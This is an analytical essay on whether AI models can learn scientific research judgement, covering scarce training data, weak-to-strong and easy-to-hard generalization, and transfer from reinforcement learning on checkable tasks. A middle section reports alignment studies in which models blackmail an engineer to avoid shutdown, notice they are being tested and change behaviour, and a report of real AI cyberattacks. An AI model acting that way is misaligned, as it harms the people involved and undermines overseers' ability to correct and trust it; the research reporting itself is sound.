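Patel makes a similar point about a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and developers could easily train for it. Patel replies that they would need one training pipeline for the way her laboratory prepares its slides, another for her next small task, and so on. Each task might be easy to train for, but a job contains too many of them, and they change from day to day.

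Reed goes further, arguing that models can't get good at most things without practice, and that for most tasks the data for practice don't exist. The internet has plenty of descriptions and advice but few step-by-step records of people doing the work. Programming is the main exception, because the programs themselves are online. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes. Github is the main public store of code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company. Training a model on advice alone is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently wouldn't help if there were no relevant data to learn from.

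He also doubts that simulated practice can fill the gap. A model that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether it is getting better at it. Even in programming, Reed notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can simulate what customers will buy if it depends on preferences that they haven't yet revealed. Reed therefore expects models to acquire most skills through slow and expensive work in the real economy. (He tells readers to discount this somewhat, because he would be very glad if it were true.)

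Scientific judgement fits this argument only in part. Papers are a bit like chess commentary, since they mostly leave out the dead ends. But an experiment's result doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, so a developer with a laboratory can produce that part of the signal itself. The result's importance is closer to Reed's market, because it depends on what other scientists do next.

Judgement about machine learning may be the easiest kind to train. Reed makes an exception for coding, where Anthropic is its own customer, and something similar seems true of machine learning experiments. An AI company chooses thousands of them, sees how they turn out and can keep the records. If progress depends on how much feedback costs, models should become good at choosing machine learning experiments well before they become good at choosing clinical trials.

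Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suggested several ways to make such skills easier to learn. Many copies of a model could work in different firms and pool what they learn, and employers could record professionals at work. Models might also come to learn from far fewer examples, as toddlers do when they learn to recognise any pig from a few pictures. Ord agrees that pooling could help, but says that 10,000 copies working for a year would still have experience of only that year. They would learn about rare types of client, but not about events that happen once a decade. He adds that Meta recently dropped a scheme to record its employees, who hated it, after information leaked.

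Ord partly accepts Reed's argument but separates intelligence from capability. He thinks a data centre might produce something like an extraordinarily bright new graduate, who could learn any job quickly but wasn't ready to run Apple. Learning a senior role could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that AI will often have to learn about unusual cases inside real organisations, while Ajeya Cotra asks whether better transfer from fields with plenty of data could make this unnecessary. Ord's argument supports a delay, but it gives no reason to think that a model with enough experience would fall short of a senior scientist's judgement.

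### Whether pretraining and scale are enough

Models might also absorb judgement from human writing, without being rewarded for it. Like Toner, Ord expects progress by this route to slow near the top of the human range. He compares it to the growth of a country's economy, which is fast while the country catches up with richer ones and slow after that. He also says the supply of text is a limit, because companies have already used all the published books and scientific papers, and another year's worth adds little.

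Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, is more hopeful, suggesting that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. Models once could not explain why a joke is funny, reason about what other people believe, or solve linguistic riddles, and now they can. The essay also reports that every ability Anthropic can measure has improved along the same curve, including less tangible ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and that progress has not yet slowed.

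Ord disagrees with this single-curve view. He says reasoning models greatly improved AI's performance in mathematics and programming, while nearly everything else, including most university subjects, was much harder to improve. Ten years ago, he says, people would have expected an AI that could prove new mathematical results to be able to run a cafe as well.

Anthropic's evidence can't settle this, because most of it comes from software work inside one company. The abilities it can measure are also a biased sample, as popular benchmarks are. The claim that models fail at a skill and then acquire it is on firmer ground, and Ord's own examples support it. He recalls that people took chess, then Go, then fluent English for the last great obstacle, and each time found that something else was missing. He concludes that nobody knows how many obstacles are left. But AI did overcome each of these,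 which should make people reluctant to say that judgement is permanently out of reach. (Chess programs used quite different methods, so the history is weaker evidence about what current methods can do.)

Anthropic has also tested judgement directly, on a small scale. Its researchers found 129 moments in real research sessions, from January to March 2026, when a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

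These scores overstate how well the models compare with humans, because Anthropic picked moments when the human could have done better. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative. With 129 cases, a rise of 13 percentage points is about twice its standard error, if the two sets of verdicts are treated as independent. That is decent evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step in a debugging session, but much weaker evidence about choosing a research programme.

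The essay calls it "genuinely unclear" whether current methods will be enough. In one of its three scenarios, more data and computation can't produce great judgement. Progress would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, the network design that all leading models share. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely, mainly because it hasn't seen progress slow.

### Whether cheap experiments can replace good choices

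A lag in judgement might also matter less than it seems. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the pace of a field would depend mainly on how many experiments it can run, and a model that chose experiments badly could compensate by running many more.

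Suppose experiments succeed or fail independently of one another. A scientist who chooses experiments with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. A model whose choices succeed 2% of the time needs about 110 experiments to have the same chance. So the model can make up for its worse choices if each of its experiments costs less than about an eleventh as much as the scientist's. That seems quite achievable for small experiments on computers.

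But somebody also has to check which experiments succeeded. If an experiment costs $c$ to run and $v$ to check, and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $(c+v)/p$. Suppose the scientist's experiments cost 1,000 dollars to run and 100 dollars for an expert to check, and 20% succeed. Each success then costs 1,100/0.2 = 5,500 dollars. If the model's experiments cost 10 dollars to run and 100 dollars to check, and 2% succeed, each success costs 110/0.02 dollars, which is also 5,500. With a free automatic check, the model's cost per success would fall to 500 dollars. Running more experiments is therefore a good substitute for judgement mainly where checking is cheap, and RL already works well on those tasks. The check also has to be accurate, since errors do more damage when successes are rare.

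How often feedback arrives also matters. Suppose a project needs five good decisions in a row, and the scientist gets each one right half the time while the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. If they find out after each decision whether it was right, and can try again, the scientist needs ten tries on average and the model needs 20. If they find out only at the end, the scientist needs an average of $2^5=32$ complete attempts and the model needs $4^5=1{,}024$, so the model's twofold disadvantage becomes 32-fold. For year-long projects, no plausible saving on each attempt would make up for that.

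Volume has worked where a score was available. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The score was the fraction of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{method's score}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's ceiling}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

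The ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much was due to the agents' judgement and how much to the volume of their work. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the winning method didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

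A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated alignment researchers*, did better on the last point. Its agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These agents also had benchmarks to improve on. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes measuring the success of such research in general as "enormously challenging".

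Volume is least useful for choosing problems. Ord imagines a machine that can prove or disprove any mathematical statement in a microsecond. He calculates that if it went through every statement, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in a plane that an OpenAI model had recently disproved. Rough arithmetic supports this. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about $1.5\times10^{27}$ strings of just 16 symbols, and going through them at a million a second would take about 48 trillion years. A real model would search far more selectively, but only because it already had some sense of which statements were interesting.

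More ideas also mean more choices. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Picking out the best ideas becomes the bottleneck if a few are worth much more than the rest, but if they are about equally good, the company needs only extra labour.

For now, people can do the picking. Anthropic's more cautious forecast assumes that they always will, and that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5% and AI makes the other 95% ten times faster, research as a whole goes

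$$\frac{1}{0.05+0.95/10}\approx6.9$$

times faster. Even if the other 95% took no time at all, the limit would be 20. That would be an enormous acceleration with no improvement in the models' judgement, as long as people's own judgement stays as good as it is. Ord points out that a researcher who hands over a four-hour task doesn't learn what she would have learned by doing it.

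## How far does learning from examples carry beyond the examples?

If models could learn scientific judgement by imitating people, the shortage of good scores would matter much less. Pretraining text contains plenty of judgement, including referees' reports, arguments about which approach will work, and essays in which scientists explain why they changed their minds. A model needs some idea of what is wrong with a paper to predict well how a referee's report continues after "The main weakness of this paper is". Nobody has to score the model's opinion, because training corrects its predictions against the words the referee wrote.

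Papers mostly leave out failed attempts, which can mislead a model that learns from the papers. Suppose researchers try method A 100 times and it works 10 times, and they try method B 10 times and it works 5 times. If they publish only the successes, there will be ten papers on A and five on B. Such a model may rate A as twice as promising as B, although B's success rate is five times as high.

Published successes also leave out part of the work. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with written solutions. The solutions skip so many steps that language models have trouble imitating them, and earlier researchers had found that models got fewer answers right when they first wrote out a solution in that style. Sun and colleagues so trained on more detailed solutions from other models. This is possible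 in mathematics because a developer can check the final answer. If a scientist never wrote down why she rejected eleven other problems, a developer has nothing to check a reconstruction of her reasons against.

Imitation therefore offers plentiful but flawed supervision. Whether that is enough depends on whether a model can do better than the examples it learned from.

### Learning from a worse supervisor

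In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI by having weak models supervise strong ones, to study how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a large model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the student's gain over the small model as a share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling. Wen and colleagues later used PGR to score their AI agents.

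If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 75% of the time after learning from the small model's labels and 90% after learning from correct labels, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

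| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close | Recovers less | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
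| Reward modelling (predicting which answer people prefer) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low | Training the student on the text of the answers first, without the preferences |

The change that helped with language raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can beat the supervisor it is trained to imitate because it already knows a lot about the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But with unlimited labels, a student should learn to copy the supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would fall to zero. Something like this began to happen when the student was much stronger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose and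 then fell during its first pass through the data.

Reward modelling is the task most like scientific judgement, since it is about what people prefer, and it had the worst results. Training on the text of the answers added 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues leave open why the language tasks had much better results.

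In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students recovered more of the gap when the weak supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. If the supervisors are human reviewers, a model trained on many reviews might therefore learn to ignore individual reviewers' quirks, but not the biases they share, which are consistent and so easier to imitate.

Later work has mostly made the limits clearer. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found with image models that the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's error. In its analysis, the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate, its confidence has to match how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long. Under certain assumptions, the student beats the supervisor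 by at least as much as the two disagree. This is encouraging for models that learn from mediocre experts, though a model that disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily right.

A more basic worry is that the OpenAI models had probably seen people do these tasks, since simple science questions appear all over the internet. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and warn that it could make their results too optimistic, because an ability that nobody has displayed in writing may be harder to bring out. But in one of their experiments, an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervised newer models whose pretraining had included no category labels, and the newer models still did much better than AlexNet. So a model doesn't need to have seen examples of the finished skill, as long as pretraining has taught it to represent what the skill depends on. Theorists are still pursuing this explanation,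 and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the effect as eliciting features from latent knowledge.

For scientific judgement, nobody yet knows how much latent knowledge there is to elicit. Measuring the upper limit requires correct labels, and there are none for how worthwhile different research problems are.

### Learning from easier problems

A developer may have reliable labels, but only for easier tasks than the one that matters. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In one experiment the models learned from high-school questions in mathematics, science and computing, and then answered college questions. Other experiments used school science, trivia, and word problems that took more steps to solve. The researchers measured how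 much of the benefit of training on hard questions the easy ones could provide:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{hard}-\text{untrained}}$$

The three quantities are a model's scores on hard questions after training on easy examples, on hard examples and on no examples. The result was usually between 70% and 100%. This held for models of several sizes and for seven definitions of difficulty, including school grade and experts' ratings.

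This measure uses the untrained strong model as its baseline, whereas the PGR uses the weak supervisor, and the choice can change the conclusion. In the example above, the student scored 75% after learning from a supervisor that scored 60%. If the student would have scored 75% without any training, it learned nothing from the weak labels, even though the PGR is 0.5. This could easily happen with capable models. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of the language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning.

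Hase and colleagues similarly suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. In some of their tests, the only training was ten examples in the prompt, which is too few to teach a model college physics. They also found that easy data can be a better use of a labelling budget than hard data, because hard questions cost more to label and the labels contain more mistakes. They cite a study in which people who had a physics PhD, or were studying for one, got up to 40% of sufficiently specialised questions wrong. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to teach judgement might do better with thousands of small experiments whose outcomes are clear than with a few disputed verdicts on whole research programmes.

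Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on easy problems from the MATH dataset, then used it to score attempts at problems of every level. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and used no solutions or answers for the hard ones. The reward model learned to check each step of a solution as well as the final answer. After RL with such a reward model, a model with 7 billion weights got 34.0% of the test problems right, compared with 31.4% when it was trained to imitate solutions from all five levels. A 34-billion-weight model reached 52.5% when the reward model helped to select from 1,024 attempts at each problem. Without the reward model, a majority vote among 256 attempts reached 46.0% at best.

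Sun and colleagues' explanation is that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to evaluate carries further. This could apply to scientific judgement, which consists largely of evaluation. However, the criteria for a good one-week experiment may have little to do with those for a good ten-year problem, whereas a step in algebra is valid for the same reason in an easy problem and a hard one. For example, it may be sensible to avoid any week-long experiment that will probably fail, but a scientist who applied that rule to whole research programmes would never attempt anything ambitious.

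The optimism of early 2024 has not held up entirely. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a test-taker (here, an AI model) of ability $a$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(a-d)$, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. Training on one level helped less the further the test questions were from that level, whether they were easier or harder, so hard examples didn't reliably prepare models for easy questions either. The pattern held across benchmarks and across models of different families and sizes.

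Hase and colleagues themselves noted that performance might begin to decline when the gap in difficulty was large enough. Together, the results suggest that easy examples help with somewhat harder problems but not with much harder ones. They also weaken the case for treating difficulty as a single scale along which a model can keep progressing once it has the right idea.

If every step has to be short, a developer could try several in a row. A model might learn to choose an overnight experiment, then a month's work, then a year's project. Each stage would need either its own reliable labels, which get more expensive as projects get longer, or labels from the previous stage's model, which would pass on that model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried something similar by passing labels up through models of increasing size. This worked well for chess, but in preliminary tests it helped only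 slightly with language and not at all with reward modelling.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

All these experiments used questions with short answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Anthropic, examined how models act in complicated situations and what kind of fine-tuning changes that. It used fictional dilemmas in which an AI model can do something seriously wrong to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that misbehaved in 22% of such tests.

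Researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. The assistant behaved well in every example, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of behaviour.

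Another set of examples did better. In these, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma that the assistant does not itself face, and the assistant answers thoughtfully and in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. About 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best on the audit. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each one to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

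Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories focused on blackmail, but training on them and the documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later RL. Adding variety to the training also helped. The model improved faster on the dilemmas when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises, even though the exercises never required the tools.

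They think a model falls back on habits from pretraining in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover. When the model is in a dramatic story about an AI, those habits come partly from science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this is right, a model that has learned to judge machine learning experiments might fall back on conventional opinion when asked about geology.

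A natural next step would be to apply the same method to research decisions, training models on scientists' reasons for choosing an experiment as well as on the choice. Good supervisors already teach students this way. But the experiments with Claude support this idea only indirectly, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their own methods work.

Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which tries to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents of bad behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who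 report the best of many attempts and whose first attempt failed in the way he describes. His assessment suggests that training that carries over is still the exception, even at a company that has worked hard on it.

Either account is only as reliable as the tests behind it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls such tests proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and describes how well the results hold in unfamiliar situations as a central research question. Models can also notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even so, OpenAI found in one study that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use.

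These results are also limited evidence about skill, because they concern character. Character is what a model tends to do, and skill is what it can do when it tries. In one transcript, an untrained model remarked that its plan might count as blackmail and went ahead anyway. It already had the relevant knowledge, so training only had to change how it used it. A model that can't tell a promising approach from a dead end may lack the knowledge itself, which no discussion of its values will supply. The success with Claude is therefore decent evidence that a small, carefully written set of examples can get a model to apply what it knows in new settings, but very weak evidence that such a set can teach it something new. Similarly, the failures Lindsey describes don't show that skills generalise poorly, because a model could be an excellent judge of experiments in every field and still be honest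 only in some contexts.

An experiment could help show whether judgement is latent in current models or missing from them. A developer would fine-tune a model on growing numbers of well-explained research decisions from one field and test it on decisions in another, checking that it hadn't simply learned new facts. If the judgement is latent, the first few hundred examples should bring most of the improvement, and the model should improve in both fields. If it is missing, the model should improve more slowly, and its gains should stay closer to the field in the examples. Toner's hope that small, hand-made sets of examples would let developers cover a wide range of tasks is much more plausible if the judgement is latent.

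## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improve uncheckable ones?

Developers have plenty of mathematics problems to train models on, but very few well-explained research decisions. This shortage would matter much less if training on mathematics also improved a model's judgement. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of transfer through ordinary conversation, such as giving advice or explaining a concept. Conversation has no answer key either, but people can compare two answers within a minute or so, which makes it much easier to experiment on than scientific judgement.

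### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

In early 2025, Chu and colleagues compared the two main kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model followed directions through city streets, training with compass directions and then being tested with left and right. On the text version of the street task, RL raised the share of correct steps under the new rule from about 81% to 92%. SFT lowered it to about 1%, because the model kept answering in the way it had practised. Chu and colleagues still found SFT useful before RL, since without it their model didn't produce answers in a form that RL could score.

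A verifier could check every answer in those experiments, before and after the rules changed. Later that year, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, with either RL or supervised fine-tuning. After RL it generalised well to other subjects, but after supervised fine-tuning it often got worse at them.

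One likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate somebody else's text. RL also seems to change the model less. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post, describes a finding that RL leaves about 80% of a model's weights unchanged, compared with about 20% for supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning can also generalise, so the contrast in Chu and colleagues' title, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", is too simple. In the experiments with Claude's constitution, which used supervised fine-tuning, the best examples changed the model's behaviour in situations quite unlike the training data. The quality of the examples probably matters at least as much as the method.

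### Separating the tasks from the rewards

A model trained on mathematics gets different questions and a different kind of score from one trained on conversation. If one of them turns out better, it's hard to know which difference was responsible. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the questions and the kind of score separately in *Where and What to Reward*.

They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw pretrained model with 4 billion weights. Every run used the same learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts, which the model went through 15 times. The prompts came from one of three collections, or from a mixture of them:

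- Math: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly in science and engineering.
- Chat: open-ended requests, such as recommending cheap places to stay in Hong Kong or helping a teacher plan a science project.

For the first two collections, either a verifier could compare the model's final answer with the known one, or a reward model could score the whole response without seeing the known answer. Only the reward model could score the chat responses. Each run's name gives the prompts and then the reward, so Math-RM means mathematics problems scored by the reward model.

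| Run | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web-RLVR | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math-RM | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat-RM | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 scores are the percentage of competition maths problems that the model got right, and HumanEval scores are the percentage of short programming tasks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test responses to open-ended requests. In both, another AI model judges each response against one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval also corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

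Training on checkable tasks can improve other skills, and in one experiment the effect was large. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised a model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, although the model hadn't practised conversation. It also improved the model's programming by 24 points with almost no programming prompts.

It also stopped well short of what direct practice achieved. After 5, 10 and 15 passes through the data, Math-RLVR scored 27.2, 29.7 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval, while Chat-RM scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2. More data from a verifier may not have helped much either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on about 230,000 questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3. (Web-RLVR was still improving by about 4 points every five passes when its run ended, so its limit is less clear.)

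This result looks like what we would expect if judgement levels off at a lower level than mathematics. The model kept the benefit of practising on checkable tasks, but further practice on them eventually added almost nothing.

The experiment also suggests that Math-RLVR was held back more by its mathematics problems than by its verifier. Chat-RM beat Math-RLVR by 31.3 points on AlpacaEval. Replacing the verifier with the reward model, while keeping the mathematics problems, closed only 4.4 points of that gap. The other 26.9 came from replacing the mathematics problems with chat prompts. On the Web questions, the same change of reward added 12.7 points. A reward model can favour clear explanations, but this makes little difference if all the questions have a short numerical answer.

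This suggests that a good grader of research plans wouldn't be enough to train scientific judgement. The model would probably also have to practise on research decisions, which leave more room for good or bad judgement than competition problems do.

Developers can train a model on both kinds of task together. When Yin and colleagues mixed equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts and used the reward model for both, the trained model scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. When they trained on one kind after the other, the order affected the results. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, so training on a checkable skill can also weaken an uncheckable one. Training on mathematics first gave the best MATH500 score of any run, 83.2, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8.

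Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics, was almost complete. Chat-RM did about as well as Math-RLVR on MATH500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The model reached 76.4 after training on only 1,000 chat prompts. It can hardly have learned much mathematics from these prompts, so the training must mostly have improved its use of mathematics it already knew.

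### How much of the gain was better conversation?

A raw pretrained model is an unusual starting point, because nobody has yet taught it to respond to requests. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with only 3% after RL on mathematics. An answer that never ends will lose most comparisons however good its content is, so some of the gain in conversation must have come from the model learning to end its answers.

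The early scores fit this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model scored 3.0 on AlpacaEval, lower than before training, and its HumanEval score had dropped to 7.3. By the fifth pass, the scores were 27.2 and 81.1. Training on competition mathematics wouldn't remove a model's ability to program and then restore it. Yin and colleagues attribute the low early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

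A fairer test of transfer would start with a model that already knows how to respond. Yin and colleagues repeated some of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an already post-trained model from Meta, and with a larger raw model. Hase and colleagues' measure for easy and hard questions can be applied here by substituting mathematics practice for the easy questions and chat practice for the hard ones. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AlpacaEval, mathematics with a verifier gave 45% of the gain from practising chat directly, calculated as (29.9 − 4.3)/(61.2 − 4.3). The table gives this share for all three models.

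| Starting model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

Most of the transfer disappeared with Llama, which could already hold a conversation. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1. Llama is hard to compare directly with Qwen because it belongs to a different model family and its mathematics improved less, by about 3 points on MATH500 compared with 8 for the smaller Qwen model. There may have been less improvement to transfer. Still, a model being trained in scientific judgement will already be able to hold a conversation, so the Llama results are probably more relevant.

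Transfer was also uneven among checkable tasks. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the smaller Qwen model scored 43.4% both before and after RL on mathematics. Practice at reasoning can't supply facts the model doesn't know, and experienced scientists' judgement depends on many facts about what has worked before.

The advantage of direct practice may be somewhat inflated, because the reward model and the AI judge are both proxies for human preferences and may share some biases. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, Chat-RM's lead over Math-RLVR on AlpacaEval shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, though the order stayed the same. Chat-RM's answers were longer, but it still led by about 14 points on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

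The experiment has two larger limits. All the models were small and answered in a single turn with a fixed limit on length. More importantly, people can see most of what makes a chat response good by reading it, but a research plan can read very well and still waste years of work.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If RL mostly helps a model use what it already knows, how much it could do for judgement depends on how much judgement the model has picked up in pretraining. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL ever does more than this. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

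$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and a test's score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves problem A half the time and problem B one time in 20. RL makes the model much better at A, but the model stops using the unusual approach that sometimes solved B.

| | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 56% | 98% |
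| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but the untrained model is much better if the user can generate 64 answers and has a way to recognise the right one.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL with a verifier in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This happened with several families of models and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL, as then practised, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but didn't give them new ones. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes RL as amplifying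 behaviours that models learned in pretraining.

Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover with Qwen3-14B. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8, but the original model was ahead at 64 attempts. The paper calls this result "decisive", which is a strong claim to base on 30 problems. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, there was no crossover on 90 problems from three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition. Math-RLVR beat the untrained model by 14.3% to 7.7% with one attempt and by 38.9% to 33.3% with 32. On the 2026 exam alone, the untrained model was ahead at 32 attempts, by 36.7% to 30.0%, a difference of only two problems.

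The narrowing may also come partly from particular training recipes. *MS-TTRL* (2026) lists newer methods that counteract it, for example by training the model directly to raise its pass@k.

Scores based on very many attempts also need careful interpretation. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program making 256 random guesses at a problem would have about a 23% chance of getting it right. An untrained model whose answers vary widely gets some of the same benefit from chance, even on problems it can't solve by reasoning.

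RL makes only small changes to a model's weights, which seems to favour the idea that it mostly brings out existing abilities. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* split these changes into components and found that, across 13 models, the strongest component alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed the changes nearly 15,000-fold on average and kept 84% to 97% of the trained models' accuracy. A change this simple can't contain much new knowledge, but it could still have large effects, for instance by making a model check its work on every problem.

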